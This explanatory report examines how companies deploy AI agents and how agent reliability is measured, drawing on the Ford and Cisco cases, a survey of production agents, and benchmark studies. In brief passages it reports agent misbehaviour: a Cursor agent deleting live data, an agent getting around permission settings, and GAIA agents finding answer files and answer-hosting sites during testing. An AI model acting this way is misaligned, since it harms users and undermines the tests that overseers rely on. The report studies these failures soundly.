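Ford spent years handing vehicle quality checks over to automated systems and let go of veteran engineers who used to do that work (Illingworth, 2026, *The Work AI Handed Back*). The AI tools did not perform as well as Ford expected, and in June 2026 the company said it had put 350 veteran engineers on the work. Only some of them were former employees, though headlines often said Ford had "rehired" them. Bussewitz's account for the Associated Press says, more carefully, that Ford hired or promoted them.

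Charles Poon, who runs vehicle hardware engineering at Ford, said the company had mistakenly thought that it could introduce AI, feed in its design requirements and get a high-quality product. This suggests that the requirements were part of the problem. Experienced engineers know which seals tend to leak and which suppliers need watching, but much of that knowledge may never have made it into a requirements document, in which case a system that checked every listed requirement correctly would still pass some defective cars.

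Ford kept using AI. In the same week that Poon spoke, it ranked first among mainstream brands in a study of new-car quality by the research firm J.D. Power, for the first time in sixteen years. The company credits both its AI and its engineers, but the ranking can't show how much each contributed.

The Swedish payments company Klarna made a similar reversal in customer service. It began recruiting human representatives again in 2025, and its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted to Bloomberg that the company had relied too much on a chatbot to cut costs. His judgment about how much work to give the chatbot would make sense even if most of its answers were correct, because the customers it couldn't help still needed somebody to talk to.

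Managers in finance, marketing, law and healthcare told the staffing firm Robert Half that they had hired for jobs like the ones they had cut because the work needed human oversight, quality control or good relationships with clients. Robert Half has a financial interest in this finding, since it earns its money by filling such jobs. An agent can be good at the tasks a company had in mind and still leave part of the job undone, because nobody wrote the other tasks down. IBM's experience suggests that a company can also automate and hire at the same time from the start. Its human resources agent answers 94% of queries, Illingworth reports, and the company is tripling its graduate hiring.

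### Cisco, where agents did scale

Cisco, the networking equipment company, is a useful comparison because it has used agents on a large scale both with and without human supervision. In the financial year that ended in July 2026, AI resolved 145,000 of its customer support cases, or about 400 a day, "with zero human intervention", according to its chief executive, Chuck Robbins, quoted in *Cisco Resolves 145,000 Support Cases Using Agentic AI* (Roche, 2026).

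Cisco has also spread agents across its own workforce. Its internal platform, Circuit, gives employees access to several AI models and lets them build agents. Tarre (2026), in *Cisco outlines enterprise approach to scaling AI adoption*, gives the company's figures: more than 100,000 users, 90% of employees using it, and average savings of six hours a week for engineers who use AI coding tools and five for staff elsewhere. (Cisco has only about 90,000 employees, so the users presumably include contractors.)

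On August 27, 2026, Cisco launched MyAgent, an assistant for all its employees that handles scheduling, support tickets and other chores across several office programs. Before the launch, use of agents on Circuit had grown by nearly 350% in a quarter, according to *Cisco Gave 90,000 Employees an AI Agent. Which Skill Expires First?* (Goryachev, 2026), a blog post by a former Cisco manager.

Running costs could have stopped a rollout of this size. Models process text in small pieces called tokens, and suppliers usually charge by the token. A chat may use a few thousand tokens, while a complex agent task can use hundreds of thousands or even millions (Estrada, 2026, *Cisco is rolling out AI agents*). Cisco's system therefore selects a model for each request instead of sending everything to the most powerful one, and much of the system runs on the company's own equipment. Cisco does not publish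 the cost separately.

Cisco attributes its progress to connecting its data, providing a secure platform and redesigning work around AI. This explanation matches that of consultants who blame stalled pilots on organisations, but Cisco has a commercial interest in it. Cisco sells the infrastructure that companies use to run AI, and the executive who announced MyAgent called it a blueprint for customers.

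Perhaps MyAgent was easier to launch than a drive-through agent simply because its users are more likely to catch mistakes in time to fix them. Cisco describes its work as "supervised autonomous workflows", in which an employee sets a goal and the agent returns with the result. If it books the wrong meeting, the employee will probably notice and can fix it, whereas a Taco Bell customer may not notice a wrong order until they get home.

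The 145,000 support cases don't have that safeguard, so that figure is more impressive but also most needs an error rate. Roche points out that Cisco's numbers mainly measure efficiency and don't establish that customers get better results. Like Yum's 2 million orders, they are counts of successes as the company defines them. If 2% of the cases had been closed with a wrong answer, that would be 2,900 customers in a year, some of whom might never have complained. Cisco has shown that agents can take on a large volume of support work, but judging their reliability would require knowing how many customers had to come back with the same problem.

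### Could a benchmark have given a warning?

Running each system once through a benchmark before launch could have revealed common errors if the test tasks resembled the real ones, with engine noise in the recordings and half-empty boxes on the shelves. It would have been much less likely to reveal a rare disaster. It also couldn't have predicted how many people would phone a bank in August, because call volume depends on more than the bot.

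| Case | Kind of failure | Could a single-run benchmark score have shown it? |
|---|---|---|
| Taco Bell, prank orders | Agent: accepted absurd quantities, with no effective limit in the scaffold | Only if the testers had thought of pranks |
| Taco Bell and McDonald's, complaints | Probably both: wrong orders, and perhaps dislike of the machine | Wrong orders yes, dislike no |
| Commonwealth Bank | Around the agent: a bad staffing forecast; the bot may have added calls | No |
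| Starbucks | Probably the tool: counting errors; uneven use by stores is possible | Partly, if tested in ordinary stockrooms |
| Cursor | Agent: deleted live data; around it: access that allowed this | Very unlikely, if the error is rare |
| Ford | Both: weak inspection, and probably incomplete requirements | Partly, but not faults missing from the requirements |
| Klarna | Around the agent: too much work moved away from people | No |

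## How are the agents that do run in production built and supervised?

Agents that reach production usually carry out a short, planned sequence of steps and then wait for a person. The best evidence for this comes from Pan and colleagues, who studied working agents between April and November 2025. They interviewed the teams behind 20 agents, 14 in full production and six in the last phase of a pilot. They also surveyed people who build agents. Of the 306 responses, 86 concerned a system in production or in a pilot, and the main survey results use only those. Respondents could skip questions, so most percentages are based on far fewer answers.

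| Finding | Share | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs at most ten steps before it needs a person | 68% | 60 survey answers |
| The agent runs fewer than five | 47% | The same 60 answers |
| The agent follows a workflow that its builders laid out in advance | 80% | 16 of 20 interview cases |
| Builders rely on people to evaluate the output | 74% | 31 survey answers |
| The team evaluates its agent without a benchmark set | 75% | 15 of 20 interview cases |
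| Builders rank core technical performance first among their challenges | 38% | 29 survey answers |

Pan and colleagues recruited the 60 builders through professional networks, industry events and an online course, so the sample wasn't random. Even with a random sample of that size, the true figure behind the 68% could be anywhere from about 56% to 79%. The researchers advise against treating their figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

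The 74% is the share of builders who said human evaluation gave them confidence in their agent's output. This category included expert reviews and deliberate attempts to break the system, so the figure doesn't mean that a person checks every output of three-quarters of agents. About half of the builders also used a second language model to score the output. The interviewed teams that did this sent low-scoring answers to experts and had people review a sample of the rest.

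The 38% is weaker evidence about reliability than it appears. It represents 11 people, and "core technical performance" also covers speed, computing resources and the ability to serve more users. Builders ranked the categories by importance, so a builder with a perfectly reliable agent could still have put this category first. The interviews are more convincing, because several teams said that their agents made more errors as tasks became more complex, and that they had to rely on experts because no suitable tests existed.

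In a typical workflow, an agent prepares insurance approvals. It looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The model has some freedom within each step but can't change their order. Only one of the 20 agents explored freely, and it worked on code in an isolated environment with strict automatic tests.

### How restrictions contain errors

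The interviewed teams also restricted what their agents could access. These restrictions limit the damage a wrong decision can do, but they don't make the model more accurate.

Six teams made their agents read-only, as the refund agent is during its pilot. If it confused two customers, it would make a bad recommendation, but no money would move unless the clerk missed the mistake. Most retailers seem to prefer this arrangement. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reports that 90% of them limit agents to looking things up. Read-only access doesn't protect privacy, though, because an agent that can read addresses can put the wrong one in a draft reply.

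Three teams used a sandbox, a copy of the live system in which the agent can act without consequences. The retailer could let the agent enter a day's refunds in a copy of the accounts. Ordinary software would then check that no refund exceeded the price paid and that no order appeared twice before transferring the refunds to the real accounts. These checks would miss a refund to a customer who had dropped their kettle, because nothing in the accounts would look wrong. Sandboxes work better for code, which a program can run and test.

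One team built a wrapper interface, a layer of simplified tools between the agent and the production systems. For example, the retailer's payment software may have functions for paying any amount to any account. A wrapper could give the agent a single tool that takes an order number and a reason, then looks up the price and the customer's original card. The agent could no longer enter the wrong amount or pay the wrong account, though it could still refund an order that didn't qualify.

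Another team gave its agent the same permissions as the employee using it. The team found this hard to enforce, because tools and documents sometimes had conflicting permissions and the agent could get around the settings. For instance, a clerk's search tool might have indexed one of the fraud team's files that she isn't allowed to open, and the agent could then quote from it.

Some teams, particularly those whose agents dealt with outside customers, required a person's approval at critical steps. Where that approval happens matters more than how many steps come before it. The refund agent issues money at the eighth of its ten steps, so a ten-step limit would let it pay the customer before anybody looked. The retailer needs to require approval after the seventh step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends more generally that human decisions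 be placed according to an action's risk and reversibility, and relaxed once the agent has proved reliable.

Agents can often wait for human approval and still respond fast enough. Of the 53 builders who answered Pan and colleagues' question about speed, 66% could accept a response time of minutes or longer. Whether the review makes economic sense depends on what the reviewer's time costs and how many errors they catch.

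### Why a better model can break a working agent

Changing the model can make a safe agent setup unsafe. Pan and colleagues found that instructions, scaffolds and tests become fitted to one model's behavior. One team with a software development agent had to keep old models running alongside new ones because upgrades could break its workflows.

Switching to a better model can make an agent worse. Suppose the refund agent's first model often forgot to check when a parcel had arrived, so the builders told it never to issue a refund without a delivery date. That model followed the instruction loosely and still refunded customers whose parcels were lost. A newer model that follows instructions more exactly will deny those customers refunds, because a lost parcel has no delivery date.

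The existing tests may not help builders check a new model. A test that requires the agent to search the orders before the policy will fail a model that searches the policy first, even if it does both correctly. Tests written to catch the old model's mistakes may also miss the new model's.

Long instructions probably add to the problem. Among agents whose builders reported a length, about 12% had instructions of more than 10,000 tokens, and interviewed teams said such instructions grew as they added exceptions and safeguards. Any of these additions might affect a new model differently. Fine-tuning, or training a model further on a company's own examples, also makes an agent depend on a particular model version, because the company has to repeat the training for each new one. This was one reason 14 of the 20 teams used models without fine-tuning them.

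The retailer therefore needs to test its agent again before switching models. It can put this off by keeping the old model, but only until the supplier withdraws it.

### Does the ten-step picture still hold in 2026?

The teams Pan and colleagues interviewed used models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, which newer models have since overtaken. More recent data come mainly from companies that sell agents. These companies can measure use directly, but they also benefit when customers let agents do more.

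Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. Each user instruction set off around ten actions on average, such as reading a file or running a command. In about 2% of sessions, the average was above 100. The overall average resembles Pan and colleagues' ten steps partly by coincidence, because they asked how many steps an agent could take before it needed a person, while Anthropic counted how many it took before the user wrote again. Anthropic also left out automated use with no person in the conversation, where long runs seem most likely.

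Agents also typically worked for short stretches. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the median stretch of work without a stop lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The longest stretches grew quickly, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

OpenAI's data on its own agent, Codex, show a similar gap between ordinary and heavy users. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the share of individual users who had made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours had risen from 2.1% to 25.6%. The hours are a model's estimates of the work requested, and they don't show how often Codex succeeded. On one day in June 2026, the median OpenAI employee had agents running for 2.5 hours, while the heaviest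 1% averaged about 71 hours by running several at once. The median user outside OpenAI still used Codex only occasionally during the day.

Long tasks can also involve a lot of supervision. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The users were OpenAI's own researchers, who presumably know how to instruct an agent.

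Ten steps is therefore still a fair description of ordinary interactive use, but a growing minority of users go far beyond it. Experienced users also supervise coding agents differently. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users who had run 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to be watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong.

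In August 2026 Anthropic replaced a person's approval of each action with an automated check as the default in Claude Code on most of its subscription plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that users had been approving 97% of these requests, though they rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed. Anthropic still recommends that a person review the actions for high-stakes changes to live systems. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that 52.3% check the result after the agent finishes, while 30.8% review changes step by step.

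A company can't simply apply these practices to the refund agent. A programmer can usually reject bad code before customers use it, but once the agent has paid a refund, the money has already been sent.

There is less evidence about other kinds of work. Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool calls by agents that its customers had built. It estimated that 73% had a person involved in some way and that only 0.8% were irreversible. The 73% is probably too high, because the model that classified the calls sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Nearly half of the calls were for software work, so the figures are weak evidence about refunds in particular.

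*Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reports that most organisations in a survey of 1,100 technology professionals limit their agents' autonomy. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off. These findings can both be true, because a retailer that automates refunds up to $50 and sends the rest to a clerk fits both descriptions. More worryingly, Zorz also reports that only 49% of organisations could audit every action. If both of Zorz's figures cover the same organisations, at least 21% let agents act without sign-off and can't audit everything those agents do.

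Some companies may be growing more cautious. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that 56% of respondents with autonomous agents allowed some changes to live systems on automated checks alone, or planned to within a year, down from 75% a month earlier. Companies are unlikely to have rebuilt their systems in a month, so the drop more likely reflects changed plans or a different set of respondents.

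### Do companies give up autonomy to get reliability?

The people Pan and colleagues interviewed said they deliberately limited their agents' freedom to keep the agents stable. If this is common, a deployed agent may be far less autonomous than the one its sponsors first proposed. For example, a retailer might approve a project to handle 2,000 refunds a day without clerks and end up with an agent that drafts recommendations for the clerks, which a survey would still count as an agent in production.

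The survey offers some support. When Pan and colleagues added prototypes and research systems to the deployed agents, more systems could run for tens of steps or without any limit. But the survey observed each system only once, so it did not track how any of them changed before launch. Builders may restrict agents as launch approaches, or the least restricted prototypes may never launch. Some of the added systems were research projects that nobody intended to launch.

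The study also can't show that restrictions kept the deployed agents in use, because its main results exclude agents that companies abandoned. The abandoned agents may have been read-only and limited to ten steps too. Some agents take few steps because the task is short; processing a refund, for example, takes about ten steps however good the model is.

*The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) argues that the ten-step limit reflects what models could really do. In its tests, models acted as support staff for a simulated online shop selling computer parts, and the best model available in December 2025 failed about 40% of the 150 tasks. In one task, GPT-5 had to find support tickets that belonged under "returns". It found one but wrongly left it out. The customer had written that her package had arrived and that she wanted a refund because her son had used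 her card without permission. Newer models may well get this right. Because GPT-5 had already found the ticket, a limit on steps wouldn't have prevented the mistake, but a clerk reading the result might have caught it.

Anthropic draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that people give models less autonomy than the models could handle. It notes that the longest Claude Code runs lengthened steadily, without jumps when new models appeared, which suggests that users' trust and habits matter as well as capability. It also cites an estimate by the research organisation METR that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. However, that estimate is for a 50% success rate, which is too low for work such as issuing a retailer's refunds.

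Reliability probably explains why agents have read-only access and need approval better than it explains how many steps they take. To test this, researchers would have to follow projects from proposal to launch, recording each power the builders took away from the agent and why. They could then see what changes when a more reliable model becomes available. If a retailer lets its agent issue refunds soon afterwards, with the same staff, software and rules, then poor reliability was the reason it hadn't done so before.

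## Why can an agent score well on a benchmark and still be unreliable?

Builders usually run each benchmark task only once, so the score doesn't show whether an agent always fails the same tasks or could fail any of them.

### Two agents that both score 80%

Running each task several times gives two further measures: pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. The two are equal when k is 1, but the gap between them can become large as k grows.

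Suppose the retailer tests two refund agents on 100 old requests. Agent A always gets the same 80 right and the same 20 wrong. Agent B has an 80% chance of getting any request right on each attempt.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate in one run | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 80% | 1 − 0.2⁵ = 99.97% |
| pass^5 | 80% | 0.8⁵ = 33% |

In production an agent normally handles each request once, so at 2,000 requests a day both agents would get about 400 wrong. Agent A is still easier to deploy because it fails on the same kinds of request each time. If it mishandles an order that two people paid for, engineers can reproduce the failure, correct the instructions and rerun the request to check the correction. Until then, the retailer can send such orders to a clerk. When agent B fails, a second run will probably succeed, so rerunning the request doesn't show the engineers what went wrong.

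Agent B has an advantage if software can check the result. A coding agent like B can keep trying until its program passes the tests, and will almost always succeed within five attempts, while agent A will never solve its last 20 tasks. Even without a checker, the retailer could have agent B decide each refund five times before paying and follow the majority. If the errors are independent and the only choice is to approve or deny, this raises the success rate from 80% to 94%, at roughly five times the running cost. Neither method helps if the agent pays the customer on its first attempt.

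Real agents fall between the two. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites a 2024 result for GPT-4o on the retail tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. The model succeeded 61% of the time in single runs, but succeeded in all eight of eight runs only 25% of the time. A model with a 61% chance on every task would have managed eight in a row only 2% of the time, so GPT-4o must have had some tasks that it solved almost every time. Raising a published score to the fifth or eighth power, as people sometimes do to show how bad agents are, therefore exaggerates the problem.

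Newer models show a smaller gap, though on a different test. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports that pass^5 was 11 to 23 percentage points below the single-run score for most of the 2026 models tested. The gap for agent B would be 47 points.

### How to measure reliability separately from success

The study by Rabanser and colleagues is the most thorough attempt so far to measure reliability separately from accuracy, their term for the success rate. They took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have had to certify machines for decades, and turned them into twelve measures. Most of these run from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

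A consistent agent does the same thing when nothing has changed. If p is the share of runs in which the agent completes a given task, its outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks. With five runs per task, a task scores 1 if the agent succeeds every time or fails every time, 0.36 if it succeeds four times, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. Agent A would score 1.0 and agent B about 0.49. Other measures compare the actions the agent took, their order and what each run cost.

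Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, explains that an error in the preprint's version of this formula gave every task with mixed results a score of zero. Consistency figures quoted from the preprint are therefore too low.

The researchers measured robustness by comparing an agent's accuracy under normal and worse conditions. Fault robustness is the agent's accuracy when its tools sometimes fail divided by its accuracy when they work, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 60% scores 0.75. The researchers used the same ratio to measure how well the agent handles reworded requests and harmless changes in its data, such as a new date format.

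Predictability is whether the agent can recognise when it is likely to be wrong. After each task, the researchers asked the agent for a confidence score from 0 to 100. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches the success rate. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

Suppose the retailer's agent reports 80% confidence in every refund decision and is right 80% of the time. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help the retailer choose which refunds a clerk should check, because it is the same for every refund.

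The Brier score combines the two. The study's version is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the agent's stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that reports 90% confidence has a squared error of 0.01 when it succeeds and 0.81 when it fails.

Safety here means how often the agent breaks a rule, for example by refunding more than the customer paid, multiplied by how serious the violations are. Rabanser and colleagues average the other three dimensions into an overall reliability score but treat safety as a separate condition that an agent has to meet. If safety were averaged in, an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the other 1% would still get an excellent score.

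Their own results show why. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has a safety score of 0.96 on τ-bench, even though it broke a rule in 6.4% of runs. The score is high mainly because the other runs had no violations, and it would still be 0.94 if every violation had been of the most serious kind. At the same rate, a refund agent that handled 2,000 requests a day would break rules in 128 of them. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models.

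### What happened when 15 models repeated their tasks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files or running code, and each has one correct answer. In the airline part of τ-bench, the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or issues refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its original 50 tasks, for reasons explained later.

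The researchers planned to run each task five times. Where a model allowed it, they also set its temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero. Results can still vary, because rounding errors depend on how busy the supplier's computers are, and one different word early on can lead to a different search. Some of the inconsistency may come from outside the agent, because the simulated customer and the web pages that GAIA questions depend on may also vary.

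For the robustness tests, GPT-4o rewrote each task in five ways, with typos and abbreviations like a real user's. The test software also made tools fail with a probability of 0.2.

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose sharply but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, perhaps because GAIA's open-ended questions give agents more ways to go wrong. Averaged over both benchmarks, accuracy ranges from 16.7% for the weakest agent to 80.0% for the strongest, while reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

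Part of this contrast comes from the scale. According to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, Claude 3 Haiku completed only 20.5% of the tasks and broke a rule in nearly two-thirds of its runs, yet its reliability score was 0.70. It failed consistently, and rewording the requests didn't make it worse. A scale that gives such an agent 0.70 leaves little room for better agents to score higher.

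Comparing two models from one company is more informative. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The table takes its τ-bench results from Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching page for GPT-5.2, and its GAIA results from Princeton's *Benchmark* page.

| | τ-bench, GPT-5.2 | τ-bench, GPT-5.5 | GAIA, GPT-5.2 | GAIA, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% | 33.2% | 62.8% |
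| Outcome consistency | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Calibration | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.91 |

Accuracy rose by 19 points on one benchmark and nearly 30 on the other, but consistency hardly changed. The τ-bench figures fit three runs of each of the 26 tasks, rather than the five in the paper (79.5% is 62 of 78 runs). On that basis, GPT-5.2 passed some runs and failed others on six tasks, and GPT-5.5 did so on five. An agent like B, with a 79.5% chance of passing each task, would have had mixed results on about 13, so GPT-5.5 is closer to agent A.

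The same figures also show a large gain in pass^3, from about half the tasks to about 70%. GPT-5.2 completed 12 or 13 tasks in all three runs, and GPT-5.5 completed 18 or 19. Outcome consistency doesn't reflect this gain because many of those tasks went from always failing to always succeeding, and the formula gives both a perfect score. The retailer could hand more kinds of request to the newer agent, but there would still be about as many kinds for which it couldn't predict the outcome.

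The resources used in a run were also unpredictable. GPT-5.5's resource consistency on GAIA was 0.61, which corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly half the average resource use. Agents tended to take similar actions from run to run, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model can attempt a task in more ways.

Calibration has improved in most recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 did slightly worse than its predecessor. According to Princeton, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash has the highest average accuracy of the 15 agents, at 80.0%, but a discrimination score of 0.54. If the retailer had a clerk check the refunds this agent was least sure about, the clerk would catch only slightly more errors than by checking refunds at random.

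The Brier score can hide this weakness. GPT-5.5 scored 0.844 on τ-bench, but an agent with the same accuracy that reported 79.5% confidence after every task would have scored 0.837. Most of GPT-5.5's apparent predictability therefore comes from its high success rate and a realistic estimate of that rate.

Most agents score close to 1.0 on handling broken tools, but the test was gentler than its fault rate of 0.2 suggests. In the published pseudocode, the test software itself retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time, so the agent meets a fault in about 2% of its calls. A near-perfect score therefore shows that an agent can handle an occasional error message, but it is little evidence of how the agent would cope when the order database is down for a day.

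Rewording caused more trouble, particularly on GAIA, where Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 31% of its accuracy when the questions were rephrased in casual language. Most of the leading models coped on τ-bench, probably because a booking system offers only a few valid actions, whereas a misread question can send a web search in the wrong direction. The paraphrases themselves may have caused some of the loss. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to preserve every fact, but the only filter they describe removes paraphrases shorter than ten characters, so an agent could be marked wrong because GPT-4o dropped a date from the question.

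These tests changed one condition at a time, but in production several problems can occur together. For example, a customer might write "the blue one broke" on an afternoon when the order search keeps timing out. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) proposes measuring success as a joint function of the number of repeated runs, the amount of rewording and the rate of tool failures. This is closer to production, but Khanal and colleagues note that the study covers only two models.

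### When the benchmark is wrong

An agent can also fail a task because the answer key is wrong. In 2025, Cuadron and colleagues examined the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench and found faults in 24. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the corrected τ-bench, some answer keys had the wrong passenger details, and some tasks were ambiguous or asked for flights on dates that had already passed. Other keys contradicted the airline's policy, for example by requiring the agent to cancel a booking that the policy did not allow it to cancel. An agent that correctly refused would fail, so a company choosing an agent by its score would favour one that broke the rules.

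Removing the faulty tasks raised accuracy for every kind of agent. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)* lists the model's accuracy at its highest reasoning setting as 51.6% on all 50 tasks, and the page for the corrected version lists 67.7% on the remaining 26. If both figures come from the same runs, the model passed only about a third of its attempts at the faulty tasks.

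Its calibration also rose from 0.68 to 0.81. The model had been confident about correct answers that the faulty key marked wrong, which made it look overconfident. Safety scores improved for almost all agents. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve, so bad answer keys can't explain why agents still gave mixed results.

GAIA had the opposite problem: agents could find the answers. The scaffold gave each agent access to a folder that contained the correct answer. File paths included the benchmark's name, so the agent could tell that it was taking a known test, and in many cases agents went straight to websites that host the answers. The researchers blocked these ways of finding answers for the final version of the study. They also added a missing piece of software, whose absence had made agents fail every task involving a certain type of spreadsheet.

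Faults like these can distort consistency as well as accuracy. The formula gives a perfect consistency score of 1.0 both to an agent that is right every time because it looks up the answer and to one that is wrong every time because it can't open spreadsheets. We can't infer much from either score about how the agent would behave when there is no answer file and the spreadsheet reader works.

Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* reports that in December 2025 the same group removed one set of τ-bench results from an earlier leaderboard because the agent's instructions had included examples from the test itself. The successor to τ-bench may also soon stop being useful for ranking models. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many model suppliers, uses it mainly to compare suppliers that run the same model. In OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* results for November 20, 2026, GPT-5.1 led the airline tasks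 with 80.0%, although it was about a year old. Since a model that old still leads, problems with the tasks may explain as much of the remaining 20% as the agents' mistakes do.

### Would a good enough model make these measures unnecessary?

One objection is that reliability will improve on its own as models get better. A model that always succeeds is consistent by definition, and it can be perfectly calibrated by always reporting 100% confidence. If so, companies could wait for better models and ignore the twelve measures.

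Rabanser and colleagues accept the logic but reply that it holds only at perfect accuracy. Today's models are well short of that on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder ones. Below 100%, two agents with similar scores can differ in important ways. In the dashboard's averages, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash completes 52.8% of tasks and another agent completes 50.3%. Gemini is more consistent (0.73 against 0.55), but it keeps only 76% of its accuracy when users reword their requests, while the other agent keeps 96%. A company whose software writes every request in the same format might therefore prefer Gemini, while a company whose customers type requests on their phones might prefer the other agent.

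The objection becomes stronger as an agent approaches perfection on one narrow job. An agent with a 99% chance of success on every request has a pass^5 of 95%, so inconsistency is a small concern. Some agent may reach this level on a task as simple as a ten-step refund. At 2,000 requests a day, it would still make about 20 mistakes, and the retailer would want to know whether these were refunds that were off by a few cents or payments to strangers. It would also want to know whether the 99% was measured on tidy test requests. Higher accuracy makes consistency less of a separate concern, but the retailer would still need to test safety and robustness.

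The study's scores may reflect the test setup and chance as well as the models. The researchers used only one scaffold for each benchmark. A scaffold that verified every refund amount, or asked the customer to confirm an ambiguous request, might make the same model far more reliable. The researchers have not yet tested widely used coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Setting the temperature to zero may also have made some agents look steadier than they would be in normal use. Each τ-bench task counts for nearly four percentage points, so the difference between five mixed results and six could easily be chance.

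Two benchmarks also cover little of what companies ask agents to do. One tests airline customer service, which is fairly close to the retailer's refunds, while GAIA is closer to the work of a research assistant. Neither includes work that goes on for days, where errors have more time to build up. GPT-5.5 scored 0.83 for outcome consistency on one benchmark and 0.60 on the other, so even a single model's consistency depends heavily on the job. The newest model in the study dates from May 2026, and stronger ones have come out since.

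## Why do agents fail more often on longer tasks?

Each extra step in a task gives an agent another chance to make a mistake. In the simplest model, the agent gets each step right with the same probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the task. The chance of completing an N-step task is then p^N.

An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes the ten-step refund 0.99¹⁰ = 90.4% of the time. At 2,000 refunds a day, about 190 go wrong. On a 69-step task, the same agent fails slightly more often than it succeeds. To complete 99% of ten-step refunds, it would have to get 99.9% of steps right.

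The model assumes that the agent never recovers from an error. In practice, an agent that opens the wrong customer's order may notice that the order has no kettle and search again.

The model also holds only if errors at different steps are independent. Suppose instead that the agent misunderstands 1% of customers and gets every step wrong for them, but makes no mistakes for anyone else. Its error rate is still 1% per step, yet it completes 99% of tasks, whether they have ten steps or 69. If errors cluster in the same tasks, the agent completes more long tasks than p^N predicts.

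### How METR measures the length of a task

Steps are hard to count, since one agent may find an order in a single search and another may need five. METR instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed at a given rate, usually 50% or 80%. Agents typically work several times faster than people, so an agent's time horizon is not the time it spends working.

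METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays experienced professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It then runs each agent several times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

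Here t is the task's length, h is the agent's 50% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

In March 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, meaning it would complete about half of the tasks that take a human expert that long. METR's analysis implies an 80% horizon of only a little over an hour. Newer models are stronger, but their horizons are harder to measure.

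Even the 12-hour figure is very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. One reason is that METR had few long tasks. According to METR, only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and it timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

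Agents can be much more reliable on some tasks than on others of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

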